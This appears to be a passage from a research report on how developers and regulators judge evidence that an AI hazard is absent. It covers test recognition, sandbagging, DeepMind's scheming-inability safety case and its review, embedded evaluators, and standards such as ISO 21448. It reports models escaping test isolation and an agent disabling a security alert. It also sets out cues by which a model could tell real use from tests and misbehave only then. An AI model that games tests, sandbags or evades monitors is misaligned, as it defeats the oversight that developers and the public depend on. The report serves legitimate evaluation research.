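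An average can also hide the situations that matter most. Suppose an agent overrides 30% of warnings in the test because it often takes them for planted text. In use, it overrides 1% of warnings on ordinary jobs. On the 2% of jobs where it concludes that nobody keeps logs, it overrides half. (The metagaming study raises this possibility, since customers with sensitive data may ask a provider not to retain it.) The overall rate in use is about 2%, so the test overstates it by a factor of 15.

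Now suppose the developer trains the agent until it stops mistaking warnings for planted text. The next 520 runs are clean, but on jobs without logs the agent still overrides half the warnings. The developer has fixed the fault that made the test results alarming but not the more serious one. Anyone who assumed the test was still biased in the same direction would conclude that the agent was now extremely safe.

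Hsu and Arnesen measured the size of the bias at success rates around 50%, so we can infer very little from their results about rare hazards, such as a failure that happens once in 10,000 warnings.

### A test has to be harmless

A developer can remove many of the signs that reveal a test, but it still has to prevent the agent from causing serious harm during the test, because it doesn't yet know that the agent is safe. In real use, a customer who wants useful work from the agent has to give it access that it could misuse. A capable agent could therefore look for evidence that its actions will have real consequences, and misbehave only when it finds some.

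Suppose that 2% of real jobs contain evidence that no harmless test could include. TV in the earlier limit is then at least 0.02, however lifelike the test is otherwise. The model can treat the other 98% of jobs as tests and behave well on them, so it doesn't need to recognize them as real.

A model might find several kinds of evidence that it is in real use. A live website may show news from after testers would have written the scenario. An outside company may send a message with a digital signature that testers can't forge. If a computer system would cost a hundred million dollars to build, the model might infer that testers are unlikely to have built it just to see whether an agent deletes a file. A model that finds traces of its own work from six months ago has probably been in use for that long.

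Before release, it is hard to measure whether a new model can tell tests from real use, because every transcript of it comes from a setting that the developer has made safe. An evaluator could build some scenarios that look like tests and others that look like real use, and check whether the model behaves the same in both. But a capable model might correctly conclude that both are tests.

The evaluator could instead make a series of tests, from obviously artificial to highly realistic, and see when the model stops recognising them. This would work for a model that reports its suspicions honestly. A model that guessed the purpose of the series could pretend not to recognise the later tests, although that is harder than recognising a test.

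Letting an agent act on real systems would remove the difference between the test and real use, but events in 2026 showed how risky that can be. In July, models that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity got around the controls isolating them from the internet, according to IT-Online's *When AI goes rogue, the right words matter* (2026). They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, as well as systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, writes that by that summer, models gaming their objectives had affected at least three laboratories, as well as companies that had never agreed to take part.

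OpenAI did not intend to give its models that access, but the incidents show why testers can't simply connect an untested model to the real world and watch. Safeguards can also change a result a great deal. OpenAI says that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in such tests fell more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal software and system prompt, which the original tests had left out. A test without those protections may be the right way to learn what a model does unrestrained, but it gives a poor estimate of what the product does.

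### More realism without much more danger

A model can't directly detect that a test is harmless, which weakens the argument from harmlessness. The coding agent's input is text: file names, tool outputs, a customer's messages and a warning. If the developer copies a real database with the owner's consent and keeps the original out of the agent's reach, deleting the copy hurts nobody. Yet until the agent issues the delete command, its input may be exactly the same as it would have been with the original.

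Developers can therefore make tests much more convincing. They can use real code and real system prompts, and fill a mailbox with years of consistent correspondence. They can also start from real sessions, as in deployment simulation. Williams and colleagues found that models took these simulations for tests at the same rate as real use, which was not true of traditional tests. OpenAI has warned, according to Infobae, that inconsistent answers from a simulated tool can still reveal that the session is simulated.

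OpenAI observes that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify, so the tests have to keep improving along with the models. A suite could become less informative even if nobody changed it. For the coding agent, a clean result from last year's model doesn't show that the same 520 tasks are convincing enough for this year's model.

Evaluators can check realism by asking skilled people to tell the tests from real jobs, giving them plenty of time and everything the model would see. If they can't do it, a model of roughly human ability probably can't do it reliably either. The agentic transcripts from 2025 would have failed this check, since human reviewers identified them almost perfectly. Passing it would be weaker evidence about a model that notices patterns people miss.

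Making tests more realistic can rule out large differences between behavior in tests and in use well before it can rule out small ones. Suppose the developer had good reason to believe that nothing could tell its tests from real jobs with more than 52% accuracy. TV would then be at most 0.04, and after 520 clean runs the override rate in use could be at most about 4.6%. That would rule out an agent that behaves perfectly in tests but overrides every tenth warning in use, but it would not rule out a hazard with a rate of 1 in 10,000.

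### Evidence from inside the model

For rarer hazards, the developer needs evidence that the agent doesn't base its behaviour on whether it is in a test, and the agent's written reasoning provides some. If an agent writes that a grader may be watching and that it should therefore behave, its good behaviour in that run is little evidence of how it behaves unobserved. The absence of such remarks is weaker evidence, because an agent can recognise a test without writing that it has. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

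Researchers can also look for an internal feature that becomes active when the model recognises a test, suppress it, and run the test again. If the agent heeds warnings before the change and overrides them afterwards, its good behaviour depended on that feature. If it heeds them both times, that is some evidence that recognition made no difference. But the model may also represent recognition in other ways, and suppressing a feature may damage unrelated abilities. To confirm that the feature tracks recognition of real tests, researchers would also need to measure it in real use, and that data is hard to obtain before release.

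Even imperfect internal evidence can help, because it bears directly on *m*. Suppose the developer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a dangerous agent would behave well in the test only because it recognised the test. If internal studies reduce that estimate to 0.5%, and nothing else contributes much to *m*, a clean result could again be strong enough to justify release.

Training records provide a different kind of evidence. If they show that a developer repeatedly rewarded an agent for behaving well only when a grader was visible, we have reason to expect the agent to keep doing so. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, four outside groups, to examine such material. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the assessors get access to model checkpoints, training and evaluation data, and monitoring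 systems, as their work requires.

Apollo Research will assess four claims: that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests don't bring out such subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind any attempt. Goodfire will analyse the models' internals. A model might defeat one of these checks by recognising a test, but defeating all of them would be harder, because its training data and its record in internal use don't depend on how it behaves in an evaluation.

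### Releasing in stages

Real use is the only setting where the developer doesn't have to argue that the test resembles real use. Suppose the developer releases the agent to fifty customers who together meet about 1,000 warnings a day. After 30 days without an override, the developer would have enough independent trials to put a 95% upper limit of about 1 in 10,000 on the override rate for those customers, without having to show that the agent can't recognise a test.

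The developer would also learn about faults nobody thought to test for, as OpenAI did when it gave some staff access to its long-running model.

However, a staged release detects a hazard by letting it happen. If the agent overrides 1 warning in 1,000, those fifty customers would see about one override on the first day. That may be tolerable if every customer has a recent backup and the developer stops the release at once. It would be unacceptable if a single failure could kill people.

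The first customers may also have tidier repositories and more patience than later ones. And a strategic agent could wait to misbehave until it had wider access, so a month of good behaviour with little at stake is weaker evidence about such an agent than about a careless one.

The developer can make a staged release less risky by adding safeguards to real use. For example, it could hold every deletion for 24 hours without changing what the agent sees when it issues the command. An override would then show up in the logs while the customer's data was still intact. Because the agent would be doing real jobs for real customers, a month without overrides would count as evidence from real use. This works for deleted files because someone can restore them, but not for a leaked password or an email that has already reached the wrong person.

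## What do developers, reviewers and regulators accept as evidence of absence?

A developer that releases its agent to fifty customers first still has to persuade its own managers, an outside reviewer or a regulator that those fifty will be safe. Engineers in older industries do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. AI developers have started to write safety cases too, and one from Google DeepMind argues directly that a hazard is absent.

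### DeepMind's argument that a model cannot scheme

In 2025, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, which includes a safety case for the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model. A year later, six outside reviewers took the argument apart. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, describe its structure roughly as follows:

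1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both the stealth of a top human and basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks that stealth, or it lacks that awareness.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore could not cause severe harm, even if it were misaligned.

This is the necessary-step reasoning described earlier, and it means DeepMind doesn't have to prove that the model has good intentions. DeepMind argues by analogy with employees that stealth is necessary. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. To argue that situational awareness is also necessary, DeepMind cites writers who think a model has to understand its circumstances before it can strategically deceive its developers.

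DeepMind tested stealth with five tasks. In one, the model has to do something forbidden and then alter or delete the traces. In another, it has to phrase prohibited content so that an automated monitor misses it. The other three test long-term rule-breaking, behaviour under a pattern of oversight, and the ability to steer a person towards a bad decision. DeepMind compared the model's results with those of a few people.

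Eleven more tasks tested situational awareness. In nine, the model could finish the task only by identifying and changing a configuration file that blocked it. The other two involved repairing a broken tool and finding information in logs.

DeepMind can conclude from failed tasks that a model is "unable" to scheme only if the tasks reflect the abilities that real scheming would require and the failures are genuine. If both conditions hold for either ability, and scheming requires that ability, the conclusion follows.

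The "or" means that only one of the two arguments has to be right. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the stealth argument is wrong, because the model has the stealth or doesn't need it, and a 20% chance that the awareness argument is wrong. If these errors were independent, the chance that both arguments are wrong would be 4%. But a model that deliberately fails tests could make both wrong. If there is a 5% chance of that, the overall chance of error is at least 5%, and adding a third ability with its own test suite would not bring it below 5%.

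### What the reviewers found

Each of the six reviewers spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They used Assurance 2.0, a method from safety engineering in which reviewers lay out the claims, arguments and evidence and then search for "defeaters", doubts that could overturn the conclusion. They also built rival arguments, called counter-cases, against the most important parts of the argument. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, to offset the confirmation bias of the people who write safety cases.

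Barrett and colleagues had trouble establishing what DeepMind was claiming. The headline claim was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but the abstract had "almost certainly incapable", and the text was mostly about harm through scheming. The paper didn't define severe harm, so the reviewers set their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. DeepMind limited the case to "internal deployment", but the reviewers could not tell whether that meant its own researchers or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services such as Search, Android and Chrome.

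The reviewers also could not tell what "the model" included. A model inside a company usually works with tools, stored memory, instructions, permissions and human supervisors. The reviewers described such a system as having eleven components and concluded that DeepMind's tests covered only one, the language model itself. The other components can supply what the model lacks. For example, an operator may describe the company's network in a prompt, giving the model information it would otherwise have to work out. A scaffold may chain together small steps, each too harmless to set off an alarm.

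The reviewers then looked for severe harms caused without stealth. In two such cases, a single bad change got past ordinary controls. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and the reviewers cite an estimate of $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

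Only CrowdStrike meets the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. Both cases were accidents, which are weak evidence about how much skill a saboteur needs, because a saboteur has to find a harmful change that looks innocent. But the examples still undermine the premise that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. If a careless engineer can get such a change past review, a model that writes code might manage it with much less stealth than a top human has.

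### Eleven tasks or three?

Barrett and colleagues count the eleven awareness tasks as about three distinct tests, since nine of them ask for nearly the same thing. Suppose the tasks were a random sample of the situations in which awareness would help a model scheme, and the model failed all of them. By the formulas in the section on clean trials, the 95% upper limit on its success rate in such situations would be 24% if all eleven tasks were independent, but 63% if there were only three independent tasks. The real tasks were not a random sample, so neither limit applies directly, but even 24% would be far too high to show that a model can't do something.

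The suite also left out several kinds of awareness. According to the reviewers, DeepMind's own account of situational awareness has three parts: knowing facts about language models and their deployment, using them to get something done, and seeking new information. The tasks mostly tested one narrow use of such facts on a Linux computer in a single session. They could not detect awareness that builds up over many sessions as a model stores what it has learned.

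The reviewers judged how strongly the evidence supported each step of the argument.

| Step | Support from the evidence |
|---|---|
| The stealth tasks reflect the stealth that real scheming needs | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro does worse than people on them | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
| A model that fails the awareness tasks lacks basic awareness | Weak |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro fails the awareness tasks | Moderate |
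| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks enough awareness to cause severe harm | Weak |

In both halves of the table, the evidence gives moderate support to claims about what happened in the tests and weak support to claims about what the model lacks in use. The stealth tasks on covering up traces and evading the monitor gave DeepMind's claim the most support, while two other stealth tasks counted slightly against it. In the decision-influencing task, current models swayed people 35–56% of the time without being noticed.

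The reviewers based these grades on the reasoning behind the likelihood ratio, but chose not to publish numbers because they would have been highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the main disagreements were about what the tests measured and whether the results carried over to real use. The two reviewers who did this work found that the exercise helped them examine the evidence, but they did not find the resulting scores useful. The same caution applies to the calculations in this report, which are most useful for showing how weak a result can be even under favourable assumptions.

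One of the reviewers' objections seems weaker than they suggest. They point out that a model might fail a long rule-breaking task because it plans badly, not because it lacks stealth. But a claim that the model can't do the task doesn't depend on why it fails. The cause does matter if the deployed system could supply the missing ability, for instance if a better scaffold did the planning. The reviewers' complaint about the untested components is therefore more important.

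### Could the model have failed on purpose?

DeepMind acknowledged that sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance in a test, might have affected the results, but according to Barrett and colleagues, the safety case offers no argument for ruling it out and no technique for reducing it. They add that the argument is partly circular. A model with even modest strategic awareness would have the means and a motive to fail a test of strategic awareness, so DeepMind has to assume the model lacks strategic awareness before it can count the model's failures as evidence of that.

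This is the earlier problem of *m*, the probability that a dangerous system has no chance of failing a safety test. Here a dangerous model "passes" by failing the tasks, and the models most able to scheme may also be the most able to fail on purpose. The reviewers don't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro sandbagged, but they list the lack of "proof" that it didn't as a gap. Scores alone can't prove that. It could be reasonable to ask a developer for weaker evidence, such as training the model on similar tasks to see whether its scores jump, or checking that the tests catch a model that researchers have trained to underperform.

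The reviewers' broadest objection would rule out almost any safety case based on testing. They note, as the NASA engineers did, that no known way of testing a system from the outside can show a failure probability of around one in a billion, the level typically required where severe harm is possible. Safety-critical industries therefore combine tests with evidence about how a system was designed, who built it and how it has performed in service, whereas DeepMind relied almost entirely on tests.

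How damaging this is depends on what the safety case was for. The reviewers applied the standard for a deployment decision, but they were unsure whether DeepMind had used the case for one or meant it as exploratory research. Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card cites the case, which is some evidence that it was used for deployment, while DeepMind's safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. The case is good as a research paper, and the reviewers praise its clear structure and openly published tests. However, it lacks most of what they looked for in grounds for release. Stating the purpose would have settled which standard to apply, as the discussion of adequacy for purpose suggested.

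DeepMind clarified the headline claim before the review began and could comment on a draft near the end. The review reports no response to its criticisms. Its authors say the gaps reflect the state of the field and are not specific to DeepMind.

### When does the claim expire?

A claim of inability becomes less reliable as models improve. DeepMind expected its case to hold for the model's immediate successors, within about four months. Barrett and colleagues object that this limit isn't tied to anything measurable. They also point out that the case depends on the model lacking abilities that the developer is working to build. Planning, understanding what other people believe and knowing its own circumstances make an assistant more useful, but they also make stealth easier.

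They recommend that a safety case list the events that would reopen it, such as a model update, a jump in test scores, a new set of tools or a wider group of users. For the coding agent, the developer could write that the 520 clean runs no longer count once the developer changes the model or lets the agent run longer than it did in the longest test. Without such a rule, the developer will tend to keep relying on the old result, because no single change seems large enough to invalidate it.

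### "Did not elicit" and "is absent"

According to thezvi, Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged in autumn 2026 to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with the same access as employees. One of the resulting documents shows how a small change in wording can turn a claim that a hazard is absent into a report of a test result.

Apollo Research, one of the outside groups OpenAI chose, studies subversion, its term for models trying to undermine the mechanisms meant to align and control them. In *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), Apollo sets out four claims that it thinks a developer must be able to make to continue safely. One is that strong tests "suggest that the model does not have a propensity for subversion". In OpenAI's description of Apollo's work six weeks later, as thezvi quotes it, the corresponding claim was that strong tests "do not elicit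 subversion".

The later wording is easier to verify, because an assessor only has to check that the tests were strong and that nobody observed subversion, but it gives less information about the model. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a propensity for subversion, and that the tests would elicit it in 60% of the models that have it. After a clean result, the sentence "the tests did not elicit subversion" is true, but there is still a 9% chance that the propensity is present. If the tests would elicit it in 95% of such models, that chance falls to about 1%. The same sentence describes both results, so a reader can't tell which probability applies without knowing how often the tests elicit subversion from models known to subvert.

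The word "strong" therefore implies the linking assumption. An evaluator could support that assumption with the positive controls described earlier, by reporting how many deliberately subversive models the same team caught with the same effort.

The weaker wording is still better for a test report because it doesn't go beyond what the evaluator saw. The inference to absence belongs in a separate step, where readers can examine it. Problems start when a decision-maker treats the report as if it already included that inference.

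Another of the four claims is that models never attempted subversion during internal use. The developer can observe only that its monitors flagged no attempts, so this claim depends on another of the four, that monitors would detect the reasoning behind an attempt. If monitors noticed half of all attempts, three separate attempts would all go unseen one time in eight. Together the four claims cover more than a test suite can, but they can't be counted as independent pieces of evidence.

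### Who checks the tests?

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will publish two reports, including a list of questions they couldn't assess. According to thezvi, OpenAI may remove confidential details, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals limit its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

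This right to describe the limits matters especially when evaluators find no subversion, because readers then need to know where the evaluators were unable to look. By contrast, one documented case of subversion is informative even if OpenAI has removed much of the surrounding detail.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders have usually tested too late, often receiving only the final version of a model shortly before its release. Apollo says such tests could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, because it happened much earlier in development. A clean result on the final version doesn't show what earlier versions did inside the company, so a claim that covers internal use needs tests or records from earlier in development.

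Of the four groups, Transluce has the task closest to this report's question. It will assess the quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training. The first assessment lasts six weeks, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce and OpenAI plan a further assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would also cover how test results affect release decisions.

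Critics think these arrangements fall well short of the pledge. thezvi notes that the assessors have no access to OpenAI's Slack messages, that OpenAI limits whom they can talk to, and that none of the four projects checks whether the company follows its own safety practices. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired said the structure makes it easy for the company to hide things. OpenAI says it wants to balance deep access with security and confidentiality, and calls this a first phase. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying the access will help assessors "uncover failures we may not have anticipated". If assessors can look only where OpenAI lets them, they are less likely to find such failures.

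### Several methods instead of one

On 3 December 2026, OpenAI described three ways it measures alignment: fixed tests for known risks, monitoring of models during training and use, and adversarial audits, in which AI agents try to provoke misbehaviour. The company also described each method's limits.

Fixed tests cover only known risks and selected environments, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report on OpenAI's account. OpenAI uses them to compare model generations, catch regressions and check repairs, and none of these uses is to certify that a hazard is absent. Audits can find problems that fixed tests miss, but their results depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources, and don't show how often a problem occurs in use.

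Monitoring finds failures that nobody thought to test for. HeadTopics' *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説 AIがテストを見抜く問題も*, a Japanese summary, gives an example from inside OpenAI. A user had told an agent not to send messages on Slack. The agent applied this to notifications from a monitoring system too, and disabled a security alert. A tester writing tasks about disobedience would probably not have thought of an agent disabling a safeguard because it applied an instruction too broadly. The example would also be hard to score under Apollo's claims, because the agent disabled a control without apparently aiming to escape it.

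OpenAI concludes that the three methods together provide more convincing evidence than any one of them. Anthropic's 2026 risk report also uses several parallel lines of argument, and it treats the realism of its tests as unfinished work. As with the two abilities in DeepMind's case, parallel lines help most when they can't all fail for the same reason. Fixed tests and audits become less reliable if a model recognises artificial situations. Monitoring real use doesn't have that weakness, but it can miss failures that leave no sign, and it finds others only after they have happened.

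HeadTopics also reports OpenAI's warning that the grounds for trusting one generation of models may not be good enough for the next, more capable one. This principle is sensible, but it leaves open what new evidence the next generation would need.

### What official texts require

Governments have so far described the problem more clearly than the evidence that would solve it. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.), which more than 30 countries and international organisations helped to guide, warns that dangerous abilities could go undetected before release because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. The report makes no policy recommendations, so a regulator can cite it as a reason to doubt a test result that shows no hazard, but not as a standard for accepting one. It also says that most efforts to manage these risks are still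 voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices into law.

Developers can voluntarily sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter asks for evaluations with internal and external validity, so signatories who report a score from a sandbox must also consider what it indicates about behaviour elsewhere.

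The chapter's section on elicitation also requires signatories to reduce the risk that a test understates what a model can do, including when the model sandbags. They should match the effort that realistic attackers could make, which supports the claim that the model cannot do something. They should also match the tools and scaffolds that signatories expect in ordinary use, which supports the claim that it will not.

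When signatories decide whether a risk is acceptable, they have to leave a safety margin for uncertainty, including possible weak elicitation and improvements to the model after testing. The Code doesn't set the size of the margin or a tolerated rate of harm. A developer could calculate a margin from its record of past forecasts, as in the example of OpenAI's simulations, but a small developer with no such record would have to rely on judgment.

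Signatories must also explain to the EU's AI Office why they consider a model's risks acceptable, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. This resembles the proposal in "Declare and Justify" that developers list and defend their assumptions, but the Code doesn't require development to stop whenever a justification is weak. The requirement's effect will depend on whether the AI Office rejects poor explanations.

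### Unknown hazards on the road

Carmakers have faced a similar problem, because an automated car can cause a crash even when nothing in it has broken. Its camera may work as designed and still fail to distinguish a white lorry from the sky. The international standard ISO 21448 covers such hazards under the name "safety of the intended functionality" and sorts driving scenarios into four groups.

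| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The car handles them safely | Engineers redesign the car or restrict its use |
| Unknown | No harm, but nobody has checked | Engineers have to argue that the remaining risk is low enough |

The bottom right-hand corner corresponds to the untested share of use, *d*, in the earlier coverage limit. Under the standard, manufacturers have to search for unknown hazardous scenarios, for instance by driving on real roads and varying conditions in simulations, and then argue that the risk from those they haven't found is acceptable. They don't have to prove that the corner is empty, but even a long list of passed tests would not make that argument on its own.

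Developers of AI agents could adopt this requirement directly. The coding agent's developer would have to say how it looked for situations, beyond those its staff had thought of, in which warnings matter, and how often it was still finding new ones when it stopped looking. The Good–Turing method described earlier can help with this, although it may take thousands of sessions.

The standard is harder to apply to general-purpose models because it relies on a stated range of use. A carmaker can limit automated driving to motorways in dry weather and have the car hand over control or stop when it starts to snow. The unknown scenarios are then only those that can arise on dry motorways. Customers who buy a general-purpose model will connect it to tools that did not exist when the tests were written, so no one can say which scenarios to include.

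A developer can restore part of that boundary in the product. The coding agent could work only in repositories with a recent backup, use only approved tools, and ask a person before continuing a session beyond the lengths tested. The claim that the hazard is absent would then cover a range of use that testers could search. Software can enforce these limits without relying on the model's judgment, whereas a rule such as "stop if the situation is unfamiliar" would depend on the agent recognizing unfamiliar situations. But the limits make the agent less useful, and customers may choose a competitor without them.

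Safety engineers in the car industry also demand more evidence when the possible harm is more severe, when people are exposed to it more often, and when it is harder for anyone to control in time. Barrett and colleagues borrowed these factors from another car standard, ISO 26262, and concluded that DeepMind's case called for very strong evidence. The factors also apply well to agents. An overridden warning matters less if the customer can restore the data within an hour, so a developer that adds reliable backups can justify release with a weaker test.

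### Four questions for each standard

A claim that a hazard is absent is hard to check unless it states the range of use it covers, the tolerated rate, the linking assumption and the grounds for withdrawing the claim. The documents discussed here differ considerably in which of these they provide or require.

| | Range of use | Tolerated rate | Linking assumption | What would withdraw the claim |
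|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's safety case | "Internal deployment", not defined | None | Stated, with little argument for it | About four months, with no measurable trigger |
| Apollo Research's four claims | A developer's own training, tests and internal use | None; attempts must never have occurred | Depends on strong tests and working monitors | Not stated |
| OpenAI's three methods | Not fixed | None | Treated as an open problem | A new generation needs new evidence |
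| EU Code of Practice | Expected use and realistic attackers | Developer sets the criteria and adds a margin | Developer has to show external validity | Developer has to describe the conditions |
| ISO 21448 | Stated driving conditions | Manufacturer sets and justifies it | Manufacturer has to argue for it | New hazards found on the road |

The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI's account, which describes methods and doesn't claim that any model is safe. But the column for the tolerated rate contains little for any of the sources. DeepMind's "could not" and Apollo's "never" imply a rate of zero, which no finite test can establish, and the two formal standards let whoever makes the product set the figure.

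Carmakers can compare their cars with human drivers, whose death rate per mile is public. The coding agent's developer could compare its agent with human programmers, but it would first have to find out how often programmers run a command despite a warning that it will destroy data.
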